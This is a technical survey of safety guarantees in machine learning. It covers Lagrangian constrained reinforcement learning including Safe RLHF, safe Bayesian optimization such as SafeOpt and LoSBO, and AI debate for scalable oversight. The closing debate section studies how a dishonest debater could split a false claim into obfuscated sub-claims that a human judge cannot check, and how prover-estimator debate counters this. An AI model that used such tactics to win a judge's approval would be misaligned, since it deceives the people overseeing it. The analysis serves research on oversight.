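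The argument also requires random sampling. Developers can make a model's output less random by lowering the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, the G² term in the bound is 100 times as large as at 1. Shrinking σ has a similar effect. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can switch it to a different response. A smoothness guarantee for the sampled policy therefore does not apply to a model deployed at temperature zero.

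## Constrained reinforcement learning: policies that meet the limits with room to spare

The guarantees so far concern a single objective, in which enough reward can make up for an occasional accident. Constrained reinforcement learning counts accidents separately. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each state and action, and a limit d on the expected total cost. Training then looks for the policy that solves

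maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected reward and J_C the expected cost. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, which earns a reward of 1 but ends in a collision on 2% of trips, or a detour, which earns 0 and is always safe. The limit is an average of 0.01 collisions per trip. The best policy takes the short route half the time, for an average reward of 0.5.

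### A price on cost

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price λ ≥ 0 and trains the policy to maximise

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

After each policy update, the Lagrange multiplier changes by η(J_C(π) − d), but never drops below zero. It therefore rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it. In the robot example the right multiplier is 50, because the expected collision penalty cancels the short route's advantage (1 − 50 × 0.02 = 0).

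Convergence proofs need the right price to be finite. Slater's condition ensures this by assuming that some policy π̄ meets the limit with room to spare, so that J_C(π̄) ≤ d − ξ for some slack ξ > 0. Let π⋆ be the best policy within the limit and λ⋆ the right price. If pricing the cost loses nothing compared with enforcing the limit, J_R(π⋆) equals the highest value of L at λ⋆. It is therefore at least the value for π̄:

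J_R(π⋆) ≥ J_R(π̄) − λ⋆(J_C(π̄) − d) ≥ J_R(π̄) + λ⋆ξ

This gives λ⋆ ≤ (J_R(π⋆) − J_R(π̄))/ξ. If rewards span a range of 1 and the slack is 0.01, λ⋆ is at most 100. The robot's detour has a slack of 0.01 and gives up 0.5 of reward, so the bound is 50, which equals the true value of λ⋆.

A large Lagrange multiplier λ magnifies errors. At λ = 100, an error of 0.001 in the estimated constraint value changes the training objective by 0.1, a tenth of the reward range. A large multiplier also slows training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound on the number of multiplier updates that grows with the square of the distance between the initial and optimal multipliers. Starting from zero, with a step size of 0.02 and an accuracy of 0.01, the bound is 250,000 updates for an optimal multiplier of 10 and 25 million for one of 100.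 Each update requires a nearly optimal policy for the current multiplier.

Slater's condition fails if costs are never negative and the limit is zero, because no policy can be strictly below the limit. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so it can't meet the limit at all if any reachable action has a positive cost. The Lagrange multiplier on the constraint then keeps rising throughout training.

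### The duality gap

The Lagrangian method searches for the multiplier λ that minimizes the maximum of L over policies. The duality gap is the difference between this minimum and the best reward within the limit. In the robot example, L is 1 − 0.01λ for the short route and 0.01λ for the detour. At λ = 50 both equal 0.5, which is also the reward of the best policy within the limit, so the gap is zero.

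Now suppose the robot must choose one route and always take it. The best policy within the limit is the detour, with reward 0, but the lowest maximum of L is still 0.5. The gap is therefore 0.5, even though Slater's condition holds.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded, Slater's condition holds and any policy is allowed. Expected rewards and costs are linear in the discounted frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state, although expected reward is not concave in the policy itself. For any two policies, some third policy has exactly the average of their frequencies, and so the average of their expected rewards and costs. The achievable combinations of reward and cost therefore form a convex set, which together with Slater's condition makes the gap zero.

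A network can't represent every such average. Paternain and colleagues assume that it can approximate any policy so closely that, in each state, the differences in action probabilities add up to at most ε. With one constraint and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, the resulting loss is at most

(1 + λ) · ε/(1−γ),

where λ is the right price after tightening the limit by ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, total reward can reach 100, and a slack of 1 corresponds to the 0.01 used above. If ε is 0.001, the tightening uses up a tenth of the slack, the price is at most 111, and the loss is at most about 11. If ε is 0.01, the tightening uses up all the slack and the theorem gives no bound. Paternain and colleagues also concede that the networks in use are mostly not such universal approximators, because they typically output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of the action distribution.

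Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range. The gap in this example is positive, but it is zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

### The average of a run and the final model

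The robot's best policy is always to take the short route when the collision penalty is slightly below 50, and always to take the detour when it is slightly above. If training finds the best policy for each penalty, the penalty hovers around 50 and the policy keeps switching between the two routes. Averaged over the run, the robot takes each route about half the time, which is optimal. But the final policy takes only one route, so it either has twice the permitted number of collisions or earns nothing.

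Many theorems guarantee only the average over all versions of the model produced during training. To use such a guarantee, a developer would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each trip. A last-iterate guarantee covers the final model, which is the one developers normally release.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with a game in which one player adjusts x to raise the product xy and the other adjusts y to lower it. With simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, the players spiral away from the equilibrium at zero, and their distance from it grows 145-fold in 1,000 steps. An optimistic method replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, an estimate of the next gradient. With this change, the distance shrinks to 0.6% of its starting value over the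 same number of steps.

Control engineering offers similar remedies for oscillation. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the ordinary Lagrange multiplier update works like an integral controller, which reacts to accumulated error, and PID methods add terms for the current error and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them. Oscillation is especially severe when a network learns a separate multiplier for every state, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a quadratic penalty to dampen it.

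### A last-iterate theorem for language models

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought the Lagrangian method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the team trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. A positive cost means a response is harmful. The team wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

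Li and colleagues analyse an optimistic version of this method with a KL penalty. Their theorem for networks makes these assumptions:

- Some parameter setting of the network satisfies every constraint with slack ξ (Slater's condition within the parameterised class).
- The learned rewards and costs never exceed R_max in size.
- Every policy in the class, including the reference policy, gives every response a probability of at least p_min.
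- The log-probabilities of responses are Lipschitz in the parameters on average, with constant C.
- Each computed update differs from the exact one by at most ε on average.

The final policy π̂ and price λ̂ after t steps then satisfy

KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂) + ‖λ⋆ − λ̂‖² ≤ A · ρ^t + B,

where A is a constant and ρ is below 1. The first term shrinks geometrically, but the residual B does not shrink with more training. It contains a term proportional to Cε/p_min². With the earlier figure of about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, p_min is at most 10⁻⁴⁷. Cε would have to be below roughly 10⁻⁹⁴ for the bound to be useful. The price bound is much less sensitive to p_min, which appears there only inside a logarithm. With R_max = 1, β = 0.05 and ξ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,300.

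The proof also treats the set of policies as convex, but a convex set of parameters does not guarantee this. In the earlier one-parameter example with three responses, the average of the policies at θ = 2 and θ = −2 gives the responses probabilities of 44%, 44% and 12%. No θ produces this policy, because the first two probabilities are equal only at θ = 0, where all three probabilities are one third. The proof also equates an exact natural-gradient step with the exact maximiser of the penalised objective. This is true for tabular softmax policies, but for a network the step is only a local approximation, and larger batches don't remove the approximation error.

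In an experiment with Alpaca-7B, Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic method met the safety constraint and got better reward and safety scores than the standard method. But they applied the optimistic correction only to the Lagrange multiplier and updated the policy with ordinary PPO steps, so the theorem does not cover the algorithm they ran.

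### A last-iterate theorem for deterministic policies

Engineers often want a controller that always acts the same way in the same situation. To get one, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, train a noisy policy and switch off the noise at the end. Instead of convexity, they assume that the Lagrangian L is smooth, that it has a saddle point (an optimal pair of policy and multiplier), and that gradient domination holds at every multiplier in the permitted range. The robot that must always take the same route violates the saddle-point assumption, even though it can meet its limits with room to spare.

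They subtract (ω/2)λ² from L, which stabilises λ but introduces a bias. Once training has reached accuracy ε, the final policy exceeds each limit by at most 4ε + ωλ⋆ on average over training runs. If λ⋆ is 100, setting ω = 0.00005 and ε = 0.00125 keeps this excess to at most 0.01. For these values, leaving out constants, the theorem requires about 130,000 updates with exact gradients under the PL inequality, but about 6 × 10¹⁵ with gradients estimated from samples. If λ⋆ were 10, ω could be ten times larger, and the number of updates with estimated gradients would fall by a factor of 1,000. If gradient domination holds only approximately, an additional error remains however long training runs.

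Montenegro and colleagues note that training against a stricter limit can remove the excess. This uses up some of the slack and requires a bound on the Lagrange multiplier.

### Measured violations

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) tested PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with the Lagrangian method, on simulated robots. In the table, a cost of 1 equals the limit, and reward is relative to unconstrained PPO.

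| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, PPO-Lagrangian | Reward, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 | 6.06 | 1.32 | 0.22 |
| PointPush1 | 2.31 | 1.33 | 0.98 |
| AntGoal1 | 1.81 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| DoggoButton1 | 7.57 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetahVel | 36.77 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

The method greatly reduced costs but still exceeded the limit by about a third on two tasks. On DoggoButton1 it stayed far below the limit but earned almost no reward. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on camera images, PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the limits, but fluctuations in the Lagrange multiplier kept it from meeting them consistently. The PID version met them consistently.

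Results are worse when the cost limit is zero, where Slater's condition fails. *GUARD* (2023) found that Lagrangian methods rarely eliminated violations at this limit. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same for PPO-Lagrangian and attributes the failure to learning by trial and error. With a single small hazard, PPO-Lagrangian had nearly the same cost as unconstrained PPO.

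For language models, Dai and colleagues reduced the share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of Safe RLHF, as judged by human annotators. Adjusting the penalty weight on harm during training also worked better than any of the seven fixed weights they tried. But Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, showed that a model can meet a limit on average harm while many of its responses exceed it. For instance, two responses with harm scores of −10 and 5 average −2.5, so the very safe response offsets the harmful one.

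Their alternative, RePO, penalises the average of max(cost, 0), so safe responses can't offset harmful ones. This average is never negative, so no policy can meet a limit of zero with room to spare. RePO therefore uses a penalty weight that only rises, up to a cap, instead of a Lagrange multiplier. The table shows results for two models. GPT-4 judged responses to a partly different set of prompts.

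| Model and training | Average cost (limit 0) | Responses within the limit | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, initial | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, initial | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

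None of these results directly tests the assumptions of the last-iterate theorems. The main texts of the three language-model papers give no estimates of the Lipschitz constant C or the update error ε. Slater's condition is easier to confirm because it requires only one model that meets the limits with slack. Alpaca-7B after Safe RLHF met the average limit with a slack of 12.5 on the test prompts, as measured by the learned cost model. The true slack could be smaller if the cost model is inaccurate.

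### Rare severe violations

A limit on average cost allows severe harm if it is rare. If one response in 1,000 has a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of zero, the average is 0.01. A model that makes a minor error with a cost of 1 in one response out of every 100 has the same average, and the Lagrangian method penalises both equally. When costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, 999 responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 999.

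Testing may miss such cases, since a sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing none of the severe ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet even its average limit, and proposes a method that has one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

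A developer can also limit severe harm directly by assigning a cost of 1 to every severe response and 0 to all others. The average cost is then the probability of severe harm. A limit of one in a million leaves a slack of at most one in a million, so with a reward range of 1, the general upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier is at least a million.

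## Safe exploration: a known bound on an unknown function

The Lagrangian method limits an average, and a policy may exceed the limit many times before training ends. When one failed trial can wreck a robot or injure a patient, every trial has to be safe. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, searches for the best settings of a system, such as the parameters of a drone's controller, and guarantees with high probability that it never tries an unsafe one. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists applications of SafeOpt and its variants to robots, a particle accelerator and electrical stimulation of the brain.

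SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, rather than a neural network. It is a useful example because its safety claim depends largely on one number that the user must specify in advance, so it is easy to trace what happens when that number is wrong.

### How SafeOpt chooses its trials

Let f(x) be the unknown performance of setting x, and call x safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe. SafeOpt tries it, gets a noisy measurement and updates its model of f.

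A Gaussian process treats the values of f at different settings as jointly normal. A kernel k(x,x′) states how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. A common choice is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where d is the distance between the settings and ℓ is called the length scale. A measurement then reveals a lot about settings much closer than ℓ and almost nothing about settings several length scales away. For every setting the model gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which SafeOpt turns into the interval

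μ(x) ± β · σ(x).

A setting counts as safe if the lower end of its interval is at least h. Among these settings, SafeOpt considers those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one with the widest interval. The original version also uses a limit on the slope of f to extend safety from one setting to its neighbours, but a variant popular in robotics omits this limit.

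The guarantee requires the intervals to contain f at every setting throughout the run. Fiedler and colleagues use the following β, which achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ over the measurement noise:

β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) · √( 2 ln( det(I + K/λ) / δ ) ).

R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, and K is the matrix of kernel values between the settings tried so far. The user can compute the second term during the run if R is known, but has to supply an upper bound on the first term, ‖f‖, which is the RKHS norm of the unknown function.

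Suppose the threshold is 0, the noise term in β is 1, and at some setting the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. If the user assumes that the norm is 2, β is 3 and the lower bound is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6, so SafeOpt can try the setting. If the true norm is 10, β should have been 11. The lower bound is then 1.5 − 3.3 = −1.8, and the function's value at that setting may be far below the threshold.

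### What the norm measures

RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space. It contains the functions that one can build by adding weighted copies of the kernel centred at different points, along with limits of such sums. For f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x,xᵢ), the norm satisfies

‖f‖² = Σ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ,xⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j. The norm grows with the height of a function and with how abruptly it changes. Suppose f equals 1 at one setting and −1 at another. If the two settings are far apart, the norm can be as low as 1.4. If they are so close that the kernel between them is 0.9, the norm is at least 4.5.

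The role of the norm in the proof is easiest to see without noise. For a function in this space, f(x) equals the inner product of f with the kernel centred at x. The trials determine the part of this inner product that comes from kernels centred at the tested settings. The prediction error comes from the rest of the kernel at x, and the size of that remainder is exactly σ(x). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

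|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · σ(x).

For a fixed kernel, σ(x) depends only on which settings SafeOpt has tried, not on the results, so surprising measurements don't widen the intervals. The formula doesn't correct for a function that is rougher than the user assumed.

### Violations with a heuristic β or a wrong norm

Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of replaced the formula for β with a heuristic, such as a constant of 2, 3 or 4. The theorem's guarantee therefore no longer applies to those implementations. In the example above, all three constants would classify the setting as safe.

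They tested the consequences on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. With β = 2, the intervals failed to contain the function at one or more points in an average of 27% of simulated datasets, and the rate varied widely between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. When they used the formula for β, they set δ to allow failures in 1% of runs. The last column of the table shows how far the value of the final choice had risen from the safety threshold towards the best possible value.

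| Choice of β | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Formula, supposed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula, true norm 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Formula, supposed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

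With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average violation rate was below the permitted 1%. But the theorem's limit applies to each function separately, and on the worst function the rate was more than 13 times that limit. An engineer tuning one machine is dealing with one function and can't rely on the average over a hundred others.

The correct norm prevented all violations, but almost a third of the runs never started exploring. Doubling the norm more than doubled that share. The reason is that SafeOpt can only learn about a setting by trying it or something close to it. Suppose the first setting has a value of 1.5, the threshold is 0 and there is no noise. With the kernel given above, the interval rule allows the second trial to be at most √ln(1 + (1.5/B)²) length scales away, where B is the supposed norm:

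| Supposed norm | Largest first move, in length scales |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.07 |

SafeOpt searches a grid of settings. If neighbouring grid points are 0.1 length scales apart and the assumed norm is 20, it can't leave its starting point. Testing that point again adds no information, so the run is stuck. A user therefore can't just assume a very large norm to be safe.

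### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the many formulas for the RKHS norm for anything an engineer could use. Some express the norm as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, and others approximate it from below with function values at finitely many points. None converts realistic prior knowledge into a numerical upper bound. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a summary for control engineers, that nobody can currently bound the norm reliably from established engineering knowledge.

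The norm also depends on the kernel, which the user chooses. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives exact norms for simple functions between −1 and 1 under three kernels of increasing smoothness. For sin(2πx) the norms are 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7. The function |x|, which has a kink at zero, has a norm of 1.53 under the first kernel and an infinite norm under the other two. Such norms would be hard to guess even from a graph of f.

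Users can't tune the bound by trial and error either, because the safety requirement already applies to the first trial. Recent theorems still assume that the norm, or a bound on it, is known. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relaxes the assumptions about noise but assumes that the user knows the RKHS norm of the reward and of every constraint. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) assumes a known bound on the norm of each component of the system's dynamics.

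### LoSBO: a limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), an algorithm that does not need the norm for safety. It assumes that f is Lipschitz with a known constant L and that measurement errors never exceed a known bound E. The constant L limits the slope of f, unlike smoothness of a training loss, which limits how quickly the loss's slope changes.

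If a trial at x gives the measurement y, then f(x) is at least y − E. At a distance d from x, the function can be lower by at most L · d, so another setting x′ is certainly safe if

y − E − L · d(x,x′) ≥ h.

With y = 1.5, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0, every setting within 0.7 of x is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which of the safe settings to try, but a wrong kernel or β can only make the search less efficient.

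In the simulations, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%, better than SafeOpt with the true norm. However, the researchers got L by evaluating each hidden function on a fine grid, taking the steepest slope and adding 10%, and they gave SafeOpt the same L. The experiment therefore shows how well LoSBO works with a correct L, but not whether an engineer could find one.

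An engineer has a better chance of estimating L than the norm, because L is simply the most that performance can change when a setting changes by one unit. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physics or an accurate simulation. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that both L and the noise limit are usually unknown, and that estimating the Lipschitz constant of an unknown function is itself a delicate problem. Measuring L on the machine requires trials that must be safe before L is known.

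L must also bound the slope of the drop from safe settings into unsafe ones, which can be very steep. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose state is multiplied by a number *a* at each step. If the state starts at 1 and the system runs for 100,000 steps, the state ends at 0.00005 with *a* = 0.9999 and at about 22,000 with *a* = 1.0001. If performance is minus the final distance from zero, its average slope between these two values of *a* is about 100 million in magnitude. With a Lipschitz constant that large and a safety margin of 1, LoSBO could change *a* by only about 0.00000001 per trial.

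The noise limit E is often easier to find, since an engineer can test a sensor without running the machine near its limits. But normally distributed noise has no upper limit, and LoSBO never removes a setting from its safe set. One reading that is far too high can therefore leave unsafe settings in the set for the rest of the run. There is also no theorem showing that LoSBO finds a good setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly in some cases, although they saw none in their experiments.

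### Estimating the norm from data

Another approach keeps the norm but estimates it from the trials. Data alone give only a lower bound, which is the smallest norm of any function that passes through the measured points. A computer can calculate this bound exactly, but the true function's norm can be much larger if the function has a spike between measurements. An upper bound therefore needs an assumption about how the function behaves at unmeasured points.

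In *PACSBO*, Tokmak and colleagues generate random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise and compute their norms. They assume that the average norm of such functions is at least as large as the true function's norm. A standard inequality then gives an upper bound on the true function's norm that holds with a chosen probability.

The 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues assumes instead that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The true norm is then unlikely to exceed nearly all the others. In the experiments, the team generated 1,000 random functions at each step. With their settings, the algorithm can disregard roughly the 78 largest norms and use the next one as its bound. By the theorem, with 99% confidence, the bound is high enough with probability at least 90%. Since the intervals hold with probability 99%,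 the guaranteed probability of a safe run is 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%. A user can require a higher probability, but the norm bound is then larger and exploration is slower.

In a test with 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice. However, the team built these functions from random kernel sums, much like the ones the method generates, so the test is little evidence of how it performs on other kinds of functions. In another simulation, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when given a norm of 1 and missed the optimum when given 25. The new method found the optimum without unsafe trials. It also improved the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials without a safety violation.

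An engineer can't check the new assumption on a single machine, because one unknown function gives no evidence about the distribution it came from. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to nature's probability distribution, and that generating random functions amounts to imposing a prior belief on f. Data from many similar machines could make such a belief more credible, but no such data exist for the first machine of a new type.

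In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) make the belief explicit and drop both the norm and the Lipschitz constant. The user specifies a distribution of functions, which may include functions with jumps. The algorithm draws many functions that fit the data and uses their lowest and highest values at each setting as the ends of the interval. The guarantee holds if the true function follows the same distribution. The team tuned a real pendulum over 20 iterations without a violation, but says the guarantee depends on the choice of distribution. An engineer can inspect a distribution more easily than a single obscure number, but verifying it is just as hard.

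Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm of f without using random functions. They measure f on finer and finer grids and compute the smallest norm consistent with the measurements on each grid. For functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, theory describes how these norms approach the true one, so they fit a curve and extrapolate. On one-dimensional test functions, the estimates were within about 0.5% of the true norm. In one case, the version designed to give an upper bound fell below the true norm (4.49873 against 4.49880).

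That method needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid, with up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two, and every measurement must be safe. An engineer can meet these conditions when f is a computation, such as a slow control program that a faster approximation will replace. The method is no use in SafeOpt's own setting, because anyone who could safely measure f on a dense grid would already know which settings are safe.

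### Conformal methods: a fixed share of unsafe trials

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents SAFE-BOCP, a method that makes no assumption about the shape of f. It allows some unsafe trials but ensures that they make up at most a chosen fraction α of the total. It uses conformal prediction, a family of techniques that adjust a model's error margins according to how often the model has been wrong.

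SAFE-BOCP keeps a running score and derives β from it. After each trial, the score changes by

η · (u − α′),

where u is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η sets the speed of adjustment, and α′ is a target slightly stricter than α. A score of 0.95 gives β = 1.96. At a score of 1 or more, β is infinite, and the algorithm tries only settings that the user knew to be safe from the start. These trials cannot fail, so the score falls again. The score therefore can't grow without limit, and this in turn limits the number of unsafe trials.

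Suppose the user allows 10% of 50 trials to be unsafe, with η = 2 and a starting score of 0. The formula for α′ gives 0.071. Each safe trial lowers the score by 0.14, and each unsafe one raises it by 1.86. If the first trial is unsafe, the algorithm must return to known safe settings for the next seven trials. When the score is zero or below, as it is after a long enough run of safe trials, β is zero and the algorithm may try any setting whose predicted mean is above the threshold, however uncertain that prediction is.

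In simulations without noise, Zhang and colleagues gave SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP a kernel with the wrong length scale. SafeOpt aims for no violations, but its violation rate exceeded 30% for a considerable part of the run. SAFE-BOCP stayed within its 30% target throughout. With the right kernel and a large enough norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations, as expected from its theorem.

The new assumptions are about feedback rather than the function. The user must know at least one safe setting, as in SafeOpt, and must find out after every trial whether it was safe. If this feedback is noisy, the user also needs a limit on how often large errors occur, which can come from measuring the noise separately. Engineers can often meet these conditions. For example, a robot's sensors register a collision immediately. The conditions are harder to meet in a drug trial, where side effects may appear only after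 several more patients have received the drug.

The method can't be made strict enough for uses where even one violation would be a disaster. With no assumption about f, any new setting might be unsafe, so ruling out violations means never leaving the known safe settings. The published theorem allows any α above zero, but its proof works only if α times the number of trials is greater than 1, which means allowing at least one unsafe trial. The violation rate also doesn't measure severity. In one of the paper's experiments, an unsafe trial is a film recommendation that the user rates below 4 out of 5, and a 10% rate of those is tolerable, but the same rate in 50 drone flights could mean five crashes.

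## Debate: stable arguments and converged training

All the methods so far need a way to judge outcomes. For example, people compare two answers, a sensor registers a collision, or a program checks a result. As AI systems take on larger tasks, such as complex software or research projects, people may become unable to tell good work from bad in a reasonable time. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight.

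Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI models argue about an answer, a human judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. In the recursive version, one debater splits its claim into smaller claims and the opponent challenges one of them. They continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a large code change that narrows to which version of a library is on the production server. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

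The judge sees only one path through a large tree of possible arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a game of Go, which gives evidence of who plays better even though the players try only one sequence of moves. The comparison assumes that both debaters are good at finding the weak point in a bad argument.

### Obfuscated arguments

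A dishonest debater can split a false claim so that nobody can find the false part. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it came up in practice, and gave this example. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors up to √x into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which.

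If the opponent challenges a range at random, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten again. After six rounds, the challenged range contains the factor in only one debate in a million. In all the others, the judge checks a true claim and the dishonest debater wins. Training would therefore reward the false answer almost every time.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the opponent has to do. It no longer needs to find the flaw, only to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. They call the two players the prover and the estimator. The game runs as follows:

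1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability p that it is. A random draw with probability p produces a verdict, and the prover earns a small reward if the verdict matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim, and random draws turn these probabilities into answers. Each probability may depend on the answers already drawn, so the estimator can express a belief such as "exactly one of these is false".
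4. If the drawn answers support the claim, the outcome is 1, otherwise 0. The prover earns the stake times (outcome − p) if it called p too low, the negative of that if it called p too high, and nothing if it called p about right.
5. The prover chooses one sub-claim to examine next, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with a higher stake. At the bottom of the tree, the human judge's answer replaces the random draws.

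The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. To profit, the prover must know in which direction an estimate is wrong.

In the prime number example, the estimator can say that x is certainly not prime, that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that each of the ten sub-claims is therefore 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, so the prover earns nothing in step 4. If the prover then picks a range and calls 90% too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so its average gain is zero.

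### Ten sub-claims, two arguments

The estimator can use the same response against an honest prover. Whether the response works depends on how stable the argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most e in the probability of each sub-claim change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ · e.

Suppose an honest prover uses ten true sub-claims to argue that a code change works. In one version, the sub-claims are test results, and the conclusion holds if at least six of them are true. In the other, they are the steps of a proof, and the conclusion fails if any step is false. The table shows how far the conclusion's probability falls when the estimator slightly underestimates the probability of each sub-claim.

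| Error on each sub-claim | Six of ten needed, independent errors | Six of ten needed, worst case | All ten needed, independent errors | All ten needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | below 0.001% | 2% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.006% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.16% | 20% | 65% | 100% |

In the worst case, the estimator's errors occur in the most damaging combinations. At least five sub-claims must fail together to overturn the conclusion of the six-of-ten argument, so a 1% error rate on each of the ten can overturn it at most 2% of the time, which gives ρ = 2. A single failure overturns the proof, so its ρ is 10.

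The 2025 version of the paper had a stricter condition. It required the conclusion to change by less than half the error on the sub-claims, provided that each estimate was nearly right whatever answers had been drawn before it. The six-of-ten argument easily meets this condition. A July 2026 revision allows for correlated errors. Under that revision, ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its sub-claims, because an estimator can assign a 5% chance to everything being false at once.

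The protocol fixes ρ in advance and multiplies the stake by ρ at each level. With ρ = 2 and one level of splitting, the stakes are ¼ for the first verdict, ½ for the consistency check and 1 for the human judgement. The table shows the honest prover's average earnings.

| What the estimator does | Six of ten needed | All ten needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gives honest probabilities | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Denies the main claim but accepts the sub-claims | 0.5 | 0.5 |
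| Denies the main claim and spreads its doubt over the sub-claims | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The estimator does best by being honest about the six-of-ten argument, because it can consistently deny the conclusion only by holding that five sub-claims are false. Its estimates would then be off by 0.5 on average, and the judge would expose a large error. With the proof, the estimator does best by lying, because it can spread the error across the sub-claims so that each estimate is off by only 0.1.

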